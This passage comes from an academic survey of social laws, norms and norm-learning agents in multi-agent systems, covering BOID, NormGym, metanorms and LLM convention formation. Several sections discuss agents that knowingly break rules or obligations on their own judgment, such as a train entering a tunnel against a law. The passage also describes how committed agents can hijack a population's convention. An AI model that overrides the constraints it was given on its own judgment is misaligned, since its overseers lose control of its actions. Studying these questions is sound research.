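| Work at either end | 1 | 1 |
| Poach in the north | 0 | 2 |
| Poach in the south | 2 | 0 |

A robot gets 0 if a rival successfully poaches its customers, and both robots get 0 if both poach. The designer wants each robot to get at least 1.

If a convention assigns one robot to the north, the other knows the south is unguarded, poaches there and gets 2. The same happens with any other convention that has both robots work rather than poach. A convention that tells a robot to poach leaves at least one robot with less than 1. So no convention is both good enough and stable.

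A law that only forbids poaching is stable because it leaves each robot unsure where the other will be. Each robot can work at either end and get 1. A poacher might get 2, but might also meet its rival and get 0, so a cautious robot does not poach. Tennenholtz uses a game with this structure to prove that stable laws can exist in games that have no stable convention.

The protection depends on the robots being cautious, though. If a robot maximises expected utility and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is in the north, it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from poaching in the south, so it breaks the law. Such robots would obey only if they could not predict each other better than a coin toss.

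Stable laws also do not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even the most cautious robot gains by defecting against a partner that obeys a law to cooperate. Tennenholtz gives another game with no stable law, and proves that finding a stable law where one exists is NP-complete. In a social dilemma, the designer therefore has to build obedience into the agents or back the law with sanctions.

### Norms that an agent can choose to break

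Many agents of the 1990s followed the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires it would like to fulfil, and intentions, the plans it has committed to. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, added norms and obligations to this model. They argued against building norms into the program as fixed behaviour, because circumstances can make a norm obsolete and because an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms.

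They distinguish a norm from a regularity and from an obligation. Suppose everyone in an office starts work at nine. If they do so only because they take their children to school first, it is a regularity, and it will lapse in the school holidays. It becomes a norm when people start at nine because they see it as the standard, perhaps because it makes meetings easier to plan. A colleague who always comes at ten faces no set penalty but may gradually lose status. If the employer makes nine o'clock a rule and cuts the pay of anyone late more than three times, it is an obligation.

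An agent that reasons about norms explicitly is called a *deliberative normative agent*. Its reasoning has five steps, though existing designs do not all implement every one:

1. **Recognise the norm.** The agent stores it much as it stores a belief, as a statement of what members of a group should do under certain conditions. The statement may be incomplete or wrong. Dignum and colleagues supply the norms in advance, while other agents learn them, for example from the sanctions that follow a violation.
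2. **Accept or reject it.** An agent adopts a norm if it sees enough benefit in doing so. With an obligation, it can multiply the punishment by the chance of getting caught and compare the result with the cost of complying. If the fine is 10, the chance of getting caught is 20% and complying costs 3, a purely calculating agent breaks the rule. An agent that also accepts a general norm of meeting its obligations has a further reason to comply.
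3. **Form goals.** When the conditions of a norm become true, the program adds an event to the list of things the agent has to respond to. The obvious response is a plan to comply, but an unscrupulous agent may have a plan to evade the obligation, such as leaving the country.
4. **Choose.** The agent compares the plan with its other norms, obligations and intentions. For example, an academic who should attend a weekly seminar may also have an obligation to telephone someone at that hour. Dignum and colleagues rank outcomes by their benefit to society when they deal with norms, and by the punishment when they deal with obligations. They do not claim to have a complete method for combining these rankings.
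5. **Respond to violations.** Breaking one norm can bring another into force. If Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob and does not intend to do it, he should tell Bob.

Al has no duty to tell Bob until he decides not to do the task, but he has to consider that duty before he decides. Suppose doing the task would reduce Al's utility by 3, and skipping it would reduce it by 1 through lost goodwill. An agent that settles each conflict as soon as it appears would compare only these two losses and skip the task. But suppose telling Bob would reduce Al's utility by another 4, and leaving Bob to find out would reduce it by 10. Skipping the task would then reduce Al's utility by at least 5, so he should do the task.

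### BOID: social and selfish orders

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) made obligations a separate part of the agent, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. BOID is an acronym of the four parts. They list fifteen kinds of conflict, four within individual parts and eleven between parts. For example, an agent's desires conflict with each other if it wants both to smoke and to be healthy, and a desire conflicts with an obligation if it wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden.

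The agent settles conflicts between its parts by ranking them. Four parts can be ranked in 24 orders, but Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that begin with beliefs. An agent that put desires first could want a long holiday, know that it cannot get time off, and conclude that it will have the holiday anyway. Broersen and colleagues call an agent *social* if it ranks obligations above desires, as in three of the six orders, and *selfish* if it ranks desires above obligations, as in the other three.

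Each part consists of rules of the form "if this, then that". The agent starts with what it has observed and draws every conclusion it can from its beliefs. It then applies one rule from the next part, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts an observation or an earlier conclusion. Earlier parts take priority because the agent draws their conclusions first.

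One of Broersen and colleagues' examples concerns a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, and knows that its secretary has booked an expensive flight. It has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip, and it wants a good hotel. Suppose it also believes that, with this flight, it can keep to its budget only by staying in a cheap hotel. In a slightly simplified form, the two orders work as follows:

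| Step | Social agent (B, I, O, D) | Selfish agent (B, I, D, O) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next part | Obligation: keep to the budget | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Beliefs again | The hotel must be cheap | The trip will exceed the budget |
| Last part | Skip the desire for a good hotel | Skip the obligation to keep to the budget |

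Both agents have the same information, wishes and duties, but swapping two letters changes which hotel an agent books. A designer can see exactly where their reasoning diverged.

Even a social agent can break an obligation. In the table's order, intentions come before obligations, so an agent that already intends to go to the cinema goes there even if it has an obligation to visit its mother. If obligations came first, it would visit her instead. Putting intentions first makes the agent steadier, because it does not abandon its plans whenever something new comes up.

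The order does not depend on how much is at stake. The social agent would keep to its budget even if the only cheap hotel were three hours from the conference, and the selfish one would overspend by any amount for a slightly better room. An agent using the weighted decision rule would compare the gain with the loss. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to the rules as a possible extension. They also describe a version that leaves some priorities open, works out several consistent sets of goals, and then selects one. Al needs something like this because he has to compare the full consequences of doing the task with those of skipping it.

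*BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) later extended the architecture as part of a project to make explicit why an agent adopts future goals, prioritizes some of them and forms its intentions.

### Should an agent be able to break the rules?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, discuss a case that shows the benefits and dangers of both approaches. An eastbound and a westbound train share a single track through a tunnel. A social law prevents them from crashing:

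- If both trains are waiting, the eastbound train must not move.
- If one train is in the tunnel and the other is waiting, the waiting train must not move.

The law is effective but favors the westbound train, which always goes first. It also allows a train to stay in the tunnel indefinitely.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon examine what the trains would do without the law. Each train argues for an action by stating which of its values the action would promote, such as safety or progress, and then looks for objections. Entering the tunnel would promote the eastbound train's progress. The objection is that the westbound train may enter too, and a crash would damage safety, which a prudent train values more. The eastbound train therefore waits. But if the westbound train reasons the same way, it also waits, and neither gets through.

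The law breaks this deadlock, and two prudent trains have no reason to disobey it. If the eastbound train expects the westbound one to go, it gains nothing by entering. Between such trains, the law works much like a convention to keep right. It doesn't protect against a reckless train that values progress above safety, unless the designer has made the forbidden move impossible.

Suppose both trains are waiting and the westbound one has broken down. An eastbound train with the law built in as a hard constraint will wait until someone repairs the other train. A train that can reason about the law's purpose could check that the track is clear and go through. But if it is wrong about the breakdown, it may cause the crash that the law was meant to prevent.

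How sure an agent must be that an exception applies depends on the stakes. Suppose entering gains 10 if the other train has broken down and loses 1,000 if it has not. If the probability of a breakdown is *p*, entering is worthwhile only if 10*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 99%. If a mistake lost only 10, anything above 50% would be enough. Hard constraints therefore make most sense where mistakes do great harm and agents cannot reliably judge whether an exception applies. Breakable norms make more sense where mistakes do little harm or an agent can easily check the facts. For example, a car that meets a mattress on its side of an empty road can check whether it is safe to cross the centre line, and a strict ban on crossing would leave it stuck.

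Letting an agent make exceptions also makes planning harder for the others. Under a useful law, an agent can ignore the others' goals and beliefs, because its plan is certain to work as long as they obey the law. If the eastbound train may enter whenever it thinks the westbound one has broken down, the westbound train has to consider what the eastbound one believes before moving. Traffic Law 1 would be useless to robots without sensors if any of them could stop for a good reason. Hard constraints do not remove this risk entirely. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that a robot with a faulty sensor may break the law unintentionally, and that the law's guarantees then no longer hold.

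Agents cannot obey hard constraints that conflict. If one law requires the academic to attend the seminar and another requires a telephone call at the same hour, the academic has no legal action. A designer can search for such conflicts in a small, closed system such as the grid. In an office, where new duties arise every day, agents need to decide which duty to neglect and how to make up for it.

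Sanctions can keep agents from making too many exceptions, but they also discourage justified ones. For example, in SPIRE, the simulated team in which agents could abandon tasks for outside offers, defaulting on a task lowered an agent's ranking whatever its reason. To avoid punishing justified violations, the agent has to be able to give its reasons, and somebody has to judge them. Agents that represent norms explicitly have an advantage because they can report which norm they broke and what they put ahead of it.

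*Engineering norm aware BDI agents* argues that such agents need to be able to do three things: break a norm knowingly, understanding the consequences; comply by adapting a plan, for example by adding steps; and choose a different plan for the same goal because of what a norm would entail. Existing designs did not cover all three, so the paper sets out a step-by-step method for building agents that do, using standard BDI programming languages. The last two abilities reduce the need for the first. For example, a delivery robot that may not enter a ward during visiting hours can wait outside, ask a nurse to take the parcel, or make another delivery first. It has to consider breaking the rule only if all of these fail.

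In an open system, the designer has only partial control over whether a rule is a hard constraint or a breakable norm. For example, the owner of a building can make a rule unbreakable for visiting robots only by physical means, such as a locked door. For other rules, the owner has to rely on the robots to recognise the building's norms and have some reason to follow them.

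## Agents that learn the norms of their community

No rulebook lists everything that the people in a care home expect of a robot. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a new employee must learn in the common room: where to walk without disturbing anyone, when they can change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. The employee learns by watching others and noticing what gets people reprimanded. Some researchers want agents to learn norms in the same way, rather than have a designer supply them, as BOID's designer does.

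### Why designers cannot write every norm down

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the case for agents that learn their community's norms. They consider an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to design products, choose suppliers, advertise and hire. Along the way it might have to decide whether it may market pregnancy vitamins to minors, or whether to drop a supplier whom people on social media accuse of not paying taxes. The owner cannot foresee every such question, and could not work out the best answer to each even if they did.

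When a contract between people has gaps, the parties fall back on outside laws and norms. But these have gaps and conflicts too, and they change. For example, laws did not always require seat belts or forbid businesses to refuse customers because of their race. An agent with a fixed list of norms would therefore need constant updates, and the list would still be incomplete.

Hadfield and colleagues want agents to have *normative competence*, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and act differently in future. *Normative Modules* (2024) also included the ability to take part in punishing others in its earlier definition. An agent can be competent in this sense without complying with the norms. A successful con artist, for example, can predict very well what a community will punish, and uses this knowledge to avoid getting caught.

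The theory behind this view, by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, starts with punishment, which includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. If members of a group reliably punish the same acts, even selfish agents will avoid those acts. The members therefore need a shared classification of what deserves punishment, which may come from a court or parliament or exist only as a common understanding. The theory implies that AI agents should do some of the punishing. If an agent that buys supplies for a company ignores misconduct that a human buyer would have objected to, suppliers have less reason to behave well.

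### What does a person like me do here?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) drops utility altogether. It models a person as something like a large language model, which continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. A person deciding what to do in effect answers three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

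Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to eat the apple, and she will remember the prohibition whenever she sees apples. None of this requires assigning a number to how much she values apples or obedience.

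Leibo and colleagues build their definition of a norm from two other concepts:

- A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. With different precedents in memory, they would act differently.
- A *sanction* is a sign of approval or disapproval that changes how likely people are to act in a certain way.
- Behaviour is *normative* if a convention of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

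In a payoff table, a sanction lowers the payoff of the agent that receives it. For agents that learn norms, a sanction is mainly information, and it can affect people who were not its target. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears of it.

The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit, and then argument does little to change it. On this account, even calculating expected utility is a habit people learn to use where their community considers it appropriate.

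Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives work, but argue that their theory explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. The theory is somewhat less precise, though. In the two robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs imply that a sanction certain to be applied must exceed 1 to make defection unprofitable, while pattern completion yields no such threshold. It does yield the testable conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms. The theory is not independent support for Hadfield's view, because an earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), credits Hadfield with a critical part in most of its ideas.

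### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that start without norms and develop them together. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour fills more of the field, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent gains by leaving it to others.

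Agents can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs the target 10 points. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are usually free riders. Learning then works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range, a public record shows what it saw and whether it zapped.
2. Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a program that estimates from an image how likely the group is to zap in that situation.
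3. An agent that zaps gets a bonus if its classifier puts this probability at 50% or more, and a penalty if the probability is lower. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus.
4. Through trial and error, the agent learns to maximise its berries and bonuses, minus its penalties. It therefore learns both to zap when the group would and to avoid behaviour that gets it zapped.

If the classifier gives a 70% chance that the group would zap a grey agent and a 20% chance that it would zap a red one, an agent earns the bonus for zapping the grey agent and incurs the penalty for zapping the red one. Each zap also enters the record, so a slight early tendency to zap grey agents grows into a norm against free riding.

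Groups of these agents earned more on average than groups without the classifier, and their most common colour made up more than half the berries. They did not zap less, so the improvement came from choosing better targets. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because they happened to plant blue early and then punished agents that did not.

Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents with the public record, though still better than agents without a classifier. When the classifier kept training throughout, early gains soon disappeared, possibly because agents had stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifier no longer received examples and forgot the norm. The classifier also took only a single image as input, so it could learn only norms whose violations are visible in one image.

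### Inferring a norm from what others give up

Communities that obey their norms rarely punish anyone, so an agent that learns norms only from punishment has little evidence to learn from. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) let agents learn from obedience as well. Their agents assume that everyone else follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so when someone passes up an obvious gain, the agents infer that a norm may be the reason.

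The agent starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that a norm exists. It multiplies those odds by the probability of the observed action if the norm exists, divided by the action's probability if the norm does not exist.

Suppose a newcomer gives a 10% chance to the norm "do not pick apples in another agent's territory". It sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple. The newcomer estimates that the agent would do this 95% of the time if the norm existed, but only 20% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The odds were 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, and they rise to 0.11 × 4.75 ≈ 0.53, which is a probability of 35%. If the newcomer then sees two more agents walk past and a fourth take the apple, its estimate changes as follows:

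| Observation | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| First agent leaves the apple | 4.75 | 35% |
| Second agent leaves the apple | 4.75 | 71% |
| Third agent leaves the apple | 4.75 | 92% |
| Fourth agent takes the apple | 0.05/0.80 ≈ 0.06 | 43% |

Giving up the apple is informative only because the agents want to eat it. If they had just eaten and would have left the apple 95% of the time anyway, the ratio would be 1 and the newcomer would learn nothing.

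Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two ways to turn such beliefs into action. An agent can obey every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the newcomer would start leaving the apples alone after the second observation. Alternatively, an agent can draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow that set for a while, and then draw again, which lets it try out norms it is unsure of.

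In one simulation, agents learned to look after a shared orchard and to pay those who cleaned a river. These norms persisted even as newcomers gradually replaced all the experienced agents. Groups that began without shared norms could also develop them, because agents tried out tentative norms and learned from one another's attempts. The agents needed far less experience than earlier agents that learned from sanctions by trial and error.

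This speed depends on strong assumptions. The designer supplies the building blocks of every norm the learner can consider, and the learner needs a good idea of what the others want. Otherwise, an agent that simply dislikes apples would seem to be following a norm. The learner also assumes that all the others already know the norms, so it may mistake another newcomer's hesitation for obedience.

### Silly rules

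Communities also enforce norms that protect nobody, such as many dress codes and greetings. Researchers call these *silly rules*. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues found that such rules can help artificial agents learn to follow and enforce norms.

Their agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so an agent had trouble working out which berry had harmed it. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The program marked any agent that ate it, and other agents received a reward for zapping a marked agent. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, these did not have to learn what counted as a violation. The agents avoided the poison better under the taboo, because the zap came much sooner than the illness.

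Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which raised the group's total reward further. Agents that saw more violations got more practice in punishing them, and others could learn to obey only once some agents punished reliably. The extra taboo therefore helped to establish the useful one sooner.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) describes another benefit of silly rules, which is that they help members tell whether their group still enforces its norms. Serious violations may be too rare to show this, whereas people break silly rules often and with little harm to anyone. Suppose a group that enforces its norms punishes 80% of violations, and a group where enforcement has collapsed punishes only 20%. A newcomer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can be 80% sure that the group enforces its norms after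 seeing one punished violation, and over 98% sure after seeing three. If someone steals once a year but someone breaks the dress code every week, the newcomer may learn from the dress code within a month whether the group enforces its norms.

The reaction to a dress-code violation is evidence of how a group would respond to theft only if the same people enforce both norms with similar determination. Silly rules also take effort to obey and enforce, so a group benefits from them only if the information they provide is worth that effort.

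### Can language models learn an unfamiliar norm?

Language models learn many familiar norms from their training data, so a model that queues politely may not have learned to do so from the people around it. Two groups of researchers therefore invented silly rules and tested models on them.

In Li and colleagues' NormGym, a model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents. A hidden norm applies to everyone. For example, it may prescribe which exit to use, or require a queue with a bend in it. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that all can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. It then has to complete new tasks without further learning, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the task without a single violation. Across 50 norms, in a place the newcomer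 already knew, the success rates were:

| Newcomer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm it knew, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm. People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best attempt at each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are solvable rather than how well a typical person does.

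The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others obey. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed norm without punishment, but dropped the idea only when it received a red X itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it much earlier. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. The best training method raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

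Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether an agent could learn a group's norms of conversation. Agents discussed difficult exam questions, and a newcomer answered more of them correctly if the others shared their reasoning. The others did so only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though how much depended on the norm and on the model the component used.

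Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. In another experiment, messages were limited to 200 words and some members had wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying, which left them less room to answer and to follow the norm. For one of the strongest models, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

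Li and colleagues found less of this. When they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms it had mastered, and never mistook the habit for the norm. The clearer feedback in their study may explain part of the difference. A red X appears immediately after a particular move, whereas "No response" could refer to anything in a long message, which is closer to how people usually show disapproval.

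These results are evidence against a simple version of Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms. The models continue patterns well but do not reliably identify which ones a community enforces.

### Who pays for punishing?

Punishing free riders is itself a social dilemma, because it benefits the group but lowers the punisher's own payoff. In Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), a player who defects gains 3 points and lowers every other player's payoff by 1. Anyone who sees the defection can punish it, which lowers the defector's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Players who left the punishing to others avoided the 2-point loss, so willingness to punish declined and defection tended to return.

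Axelrod's solution was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. If that penalty is also 9, a player who overlooks a defection avoids losing 2 but risks losing 9. Punishing is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above 2/9, or about 22%. In Axelrod's simulations, the norm against defection persisted once the metanorm was added.

Punishing a lax player also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so players might need a further norm to make them do it, and then another to enforce that one. Axelrod avoided this endless series by giving each player a single level of vengefulness, which governed its reaction both to defectors and to players who let them off. A designer can build agents that way, but selfish agents would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

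Hadfield and colleagues list three possible reasons why people punish: an inborn taste for it, a metanorm that requires it, and a wish to show continued support for an order that would otherwise collapse. The last two could also work for selfish programs. Vinitsky and colleagues use something like the first, giving their agents a bonus for zapping in line with the group. Developers can easily add such a bonus to their own agents, but in an open system a company could leave it out and let other companies' agents do the punishing.

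Metanorms can also protect cheats. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed metanorms like Axelrod's. When the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs almost all of them cheated, and those who punished cheats were punished for disrupting order.

### Conventions among language-model agents

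When a convention is enough, no agent has to take on the burden of punishing others. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2025) examines how conventions form among language-model agents. As Anagnou and Salge describe the experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a larger population, but the populations still settled on a single name.

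Populations settled on some names more often than chance would explain, although agents without memories showed no preference. An invented example shows how this *collective bias* can arise. Suppose new agents choose A or B equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that said A says it again 70% of the time, while an agent that said B says it again only 50% of the time. The two agents therefore choose A next 70% and 50% of the time, or 60% on average. The population drifts towards A, and a designer who tested only agents without memories would not predict this drift.

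Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population abandoned its convention for theirs. The number required depended on the model. In human experiments cited by Leibo and colleagues, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group. This is a security problem for an open system, because someone who controls enough agents can change a convention without persuading or paying anyone.

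Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the bias grows with population size. A small population may still settle on either word by chance. Above a threshold, which ranged from two agents to around ten thousand depending on the model and the words, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. Anagnou and Salge count a pattern as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on something else, so they exclude these outcomes. They also point out that Ashery and colleagues told the agents what to maximise. That experiment therefore shows that models can form conventions when matching raises their score, but not which conventions they would form without a score.

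### Learning bad norms

An agent that learns whatever norms its community enforces will learn to discriminate if the community enforces discrimination. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The groups that planted blue berries are a mild example. A norm may also suit every member of the group but harm outsiders.

One reply is that an agent can know a norm without obeying it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's design, an agent's belief that a norm exists is separate from the weight it gives to obeying that norm. If a norm required refusing to serve a certain group of customers, a designer could set this weight to zero. The agent would still expect others to follow the norm, and could prepare for their reaction when it broke the norm. But the designer would first have to recognise the norm as bad, and learning was meant to help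 agents cope with norms that no designer had foreseen.

Hadfield and colleagues would have the agent make this judgement using Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an imagined, fair-minded observer of one's own conduct. Someone guided by this observer avoids what deserves blame, even if nobody would blame them. This helps when a community falls short of its own standards. If the staff of a care home profess respect for the residents but mock one of them, a robot with an impartial spectator would not join in. It helps less when the standards themselves are bad, because the spectator applies standards that the agent learned from that community.

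*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests contractualist reasoning, which judges a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. This standard also protects people who have no power to punish anyone. But to apply it, an agent has to estimate what each affected person stands to gain or lose, and agents with a social weight face much the same difficulty.

*PAVE* (2026) describes agents with a similar filter. Agents that see others break a rule and get away with it tend to do the same, so one violation can set off many. Before copying a violation, PAVE's agents check whether it would be legitimate, no matter how common it has become. This protects good norms from erosion. The same kind of check could make an agent refuse to obey a bad norm, but how well it worked would depend on its criterion of legitimacy.

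All these replies except the impartial spectator rely on a standard that does not come from the community. Relying on such a standard is compatible with the argument that designers cannot write every norm down, because they could still write a short list of things an agent must never do and let it learn the rest. Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to leave people the power to decide their own communities' norms. A longer list protects more people from bad local norms, but it moves more of those decisions from the community to the company that built the agent.

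## Whose welfare counts, and who can measure it?

An agent that gives weight to others' welfare has to estimate how much each of its actions would help or harm them. This isn't necessary for an agent that follows a keep-right rule or tries to avoid a fine. Defenders of norms and incentives see this as an advantage, because other agents' utilities are hard to learn and even harder to compare. But whoever sets a rule or a price may already have had to compare those utilities.

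### Utilities without a common unit

A robot's utilities show which outcomes it prefers and which gambles it would accept, but they have no fixed unit or zero point. If its programmer multiplies each utility by 10 or adds 5 to each, the robot makes the same choices.

Robots built by different programmers may not measure utility on the same scale. Suppose robot P can hold a lift for robot Q, which would lower P's utility by 3 and raise Q's by 2. A balanced P, which gives Q the same weight as itself, lets the doors close. If Q's programmer had scored outcomes from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, Q's gain would be 20 and P would hold the lift, although Q wants the lift no more than before. P could correct for this by cutting Q's weight to a tenth, but it would have to know that the scales differ.

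A designer could score each robot's outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A robot that might deliver a newspaper late would then have as much at stake as one that might deliver blood late to an operating theatre.

The Nash product does not need a common unit. Multiplying Q's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every option by ten, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking either, if the product uses each agent's gain over what it would get without an agreement. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that rescaling one agent's utilities can change the ranking under the sum or the minimum. The drawback of the product is that it cannot reflect the fact that Q's need is ten times as urgent as P's, because weighting Q's utilities by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

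A group can therefore rank its options without comparing its members' welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts this, but defends a broader version of the old claim that social choice requires such comparisons.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

Under Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities come from choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen as saying that Harsanyi had established "only linearity".

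Suppose two people are cautious about gambles, so that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy would give them welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another would give both 36. A traditional utilitarian, who adds up welfare, would choose the first policy because its total is 100 rather than 72. An equally weighted version of Harsanyi's sum adds up utilities instead, and is higher under the second policy, at 6 + 6 = 12 rather than 10 + 0 = 10.

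The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because there may be no separate quantity of welfare that utility fails to measure. Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but "how much better" had no exact meaning. If so, the figures 100 and 36 mean nothing until someone chooses a way to assign them, and choices between gambles provide one.

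Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with a proof. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and suppose that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. It follows that each person's welfare and utility are the same apart from their unit and starting point. Suppose instead that utility were the square root of welfare. The observer ranks welfare levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) equally, since each adds up to 100. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must also follow a weighted sum of utilities. The tie between the first two outcomes requires equal weights, but with a weight of 1 each, the third outcome scores about 14 and the others 10. The observer therefore could not extend the ranking without breaking Harsanyi's premises. A critic can still answer that someone who adds up welfare need not accept those premises about gambles.

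In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Risse had, in reply, identified a feature of expected utility theory that both critics had ignored, but he did not think it settled the matter.

Even if the replies succeed, they connect utility to welfare only within each person. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how one person's welfare compares with another's, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof does not determine the weights either. A designer who accepts both replies therefore still does not know whether P should hold the lift.

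### Estimating what others want

Hogg and Jennings's firebosses estimated their neighbours' utilities from past dealings. Treating these utilities as comparable was reasonable because every fireboss had the goal of saving land and could measure its losses in hectares. But a hectare is a fair unit only if losing one matters equally in every region.

Agents that act for people rarely have such a convenient unit. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) describe a commuter who can take a taxi for 20 units of money and arrive in 10 minutes, or a train for 5 and arrive in 30. The taxi is the better choice only if saving a minute is worth more than 0.75 units to the commuter. Choosing a treatment for a serious illness is harder, because few patients could say in advance how many side effects they would accept for a slightly better chance of a cure.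 Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent should work out every option that might be best and let its user choose. But an agent deciding whether to help strangers can't let all of them choose.

The number of calculations also grows with the number of neighbours. A robot with 20 possible actions and 999 neighbours needs 19,980 estimates to make one decision. Hogg and Jennings's remedy was to add a second level of control, at which the agent uses the danger of the fire and the number of free bulldozers to set its social weight and choose which neighbours to include. A fireboss facing a fast-moving fire considers only a few neighbours and starts work sooner. However, leaving a neighbour out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so whose welfare counts depends partly on how busy the agent is.

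### The sum, the minimum and the product

Suppose the utilities are known and comparable. Three agents must choose between three options:

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 1 | **15** | 1 | 45 |
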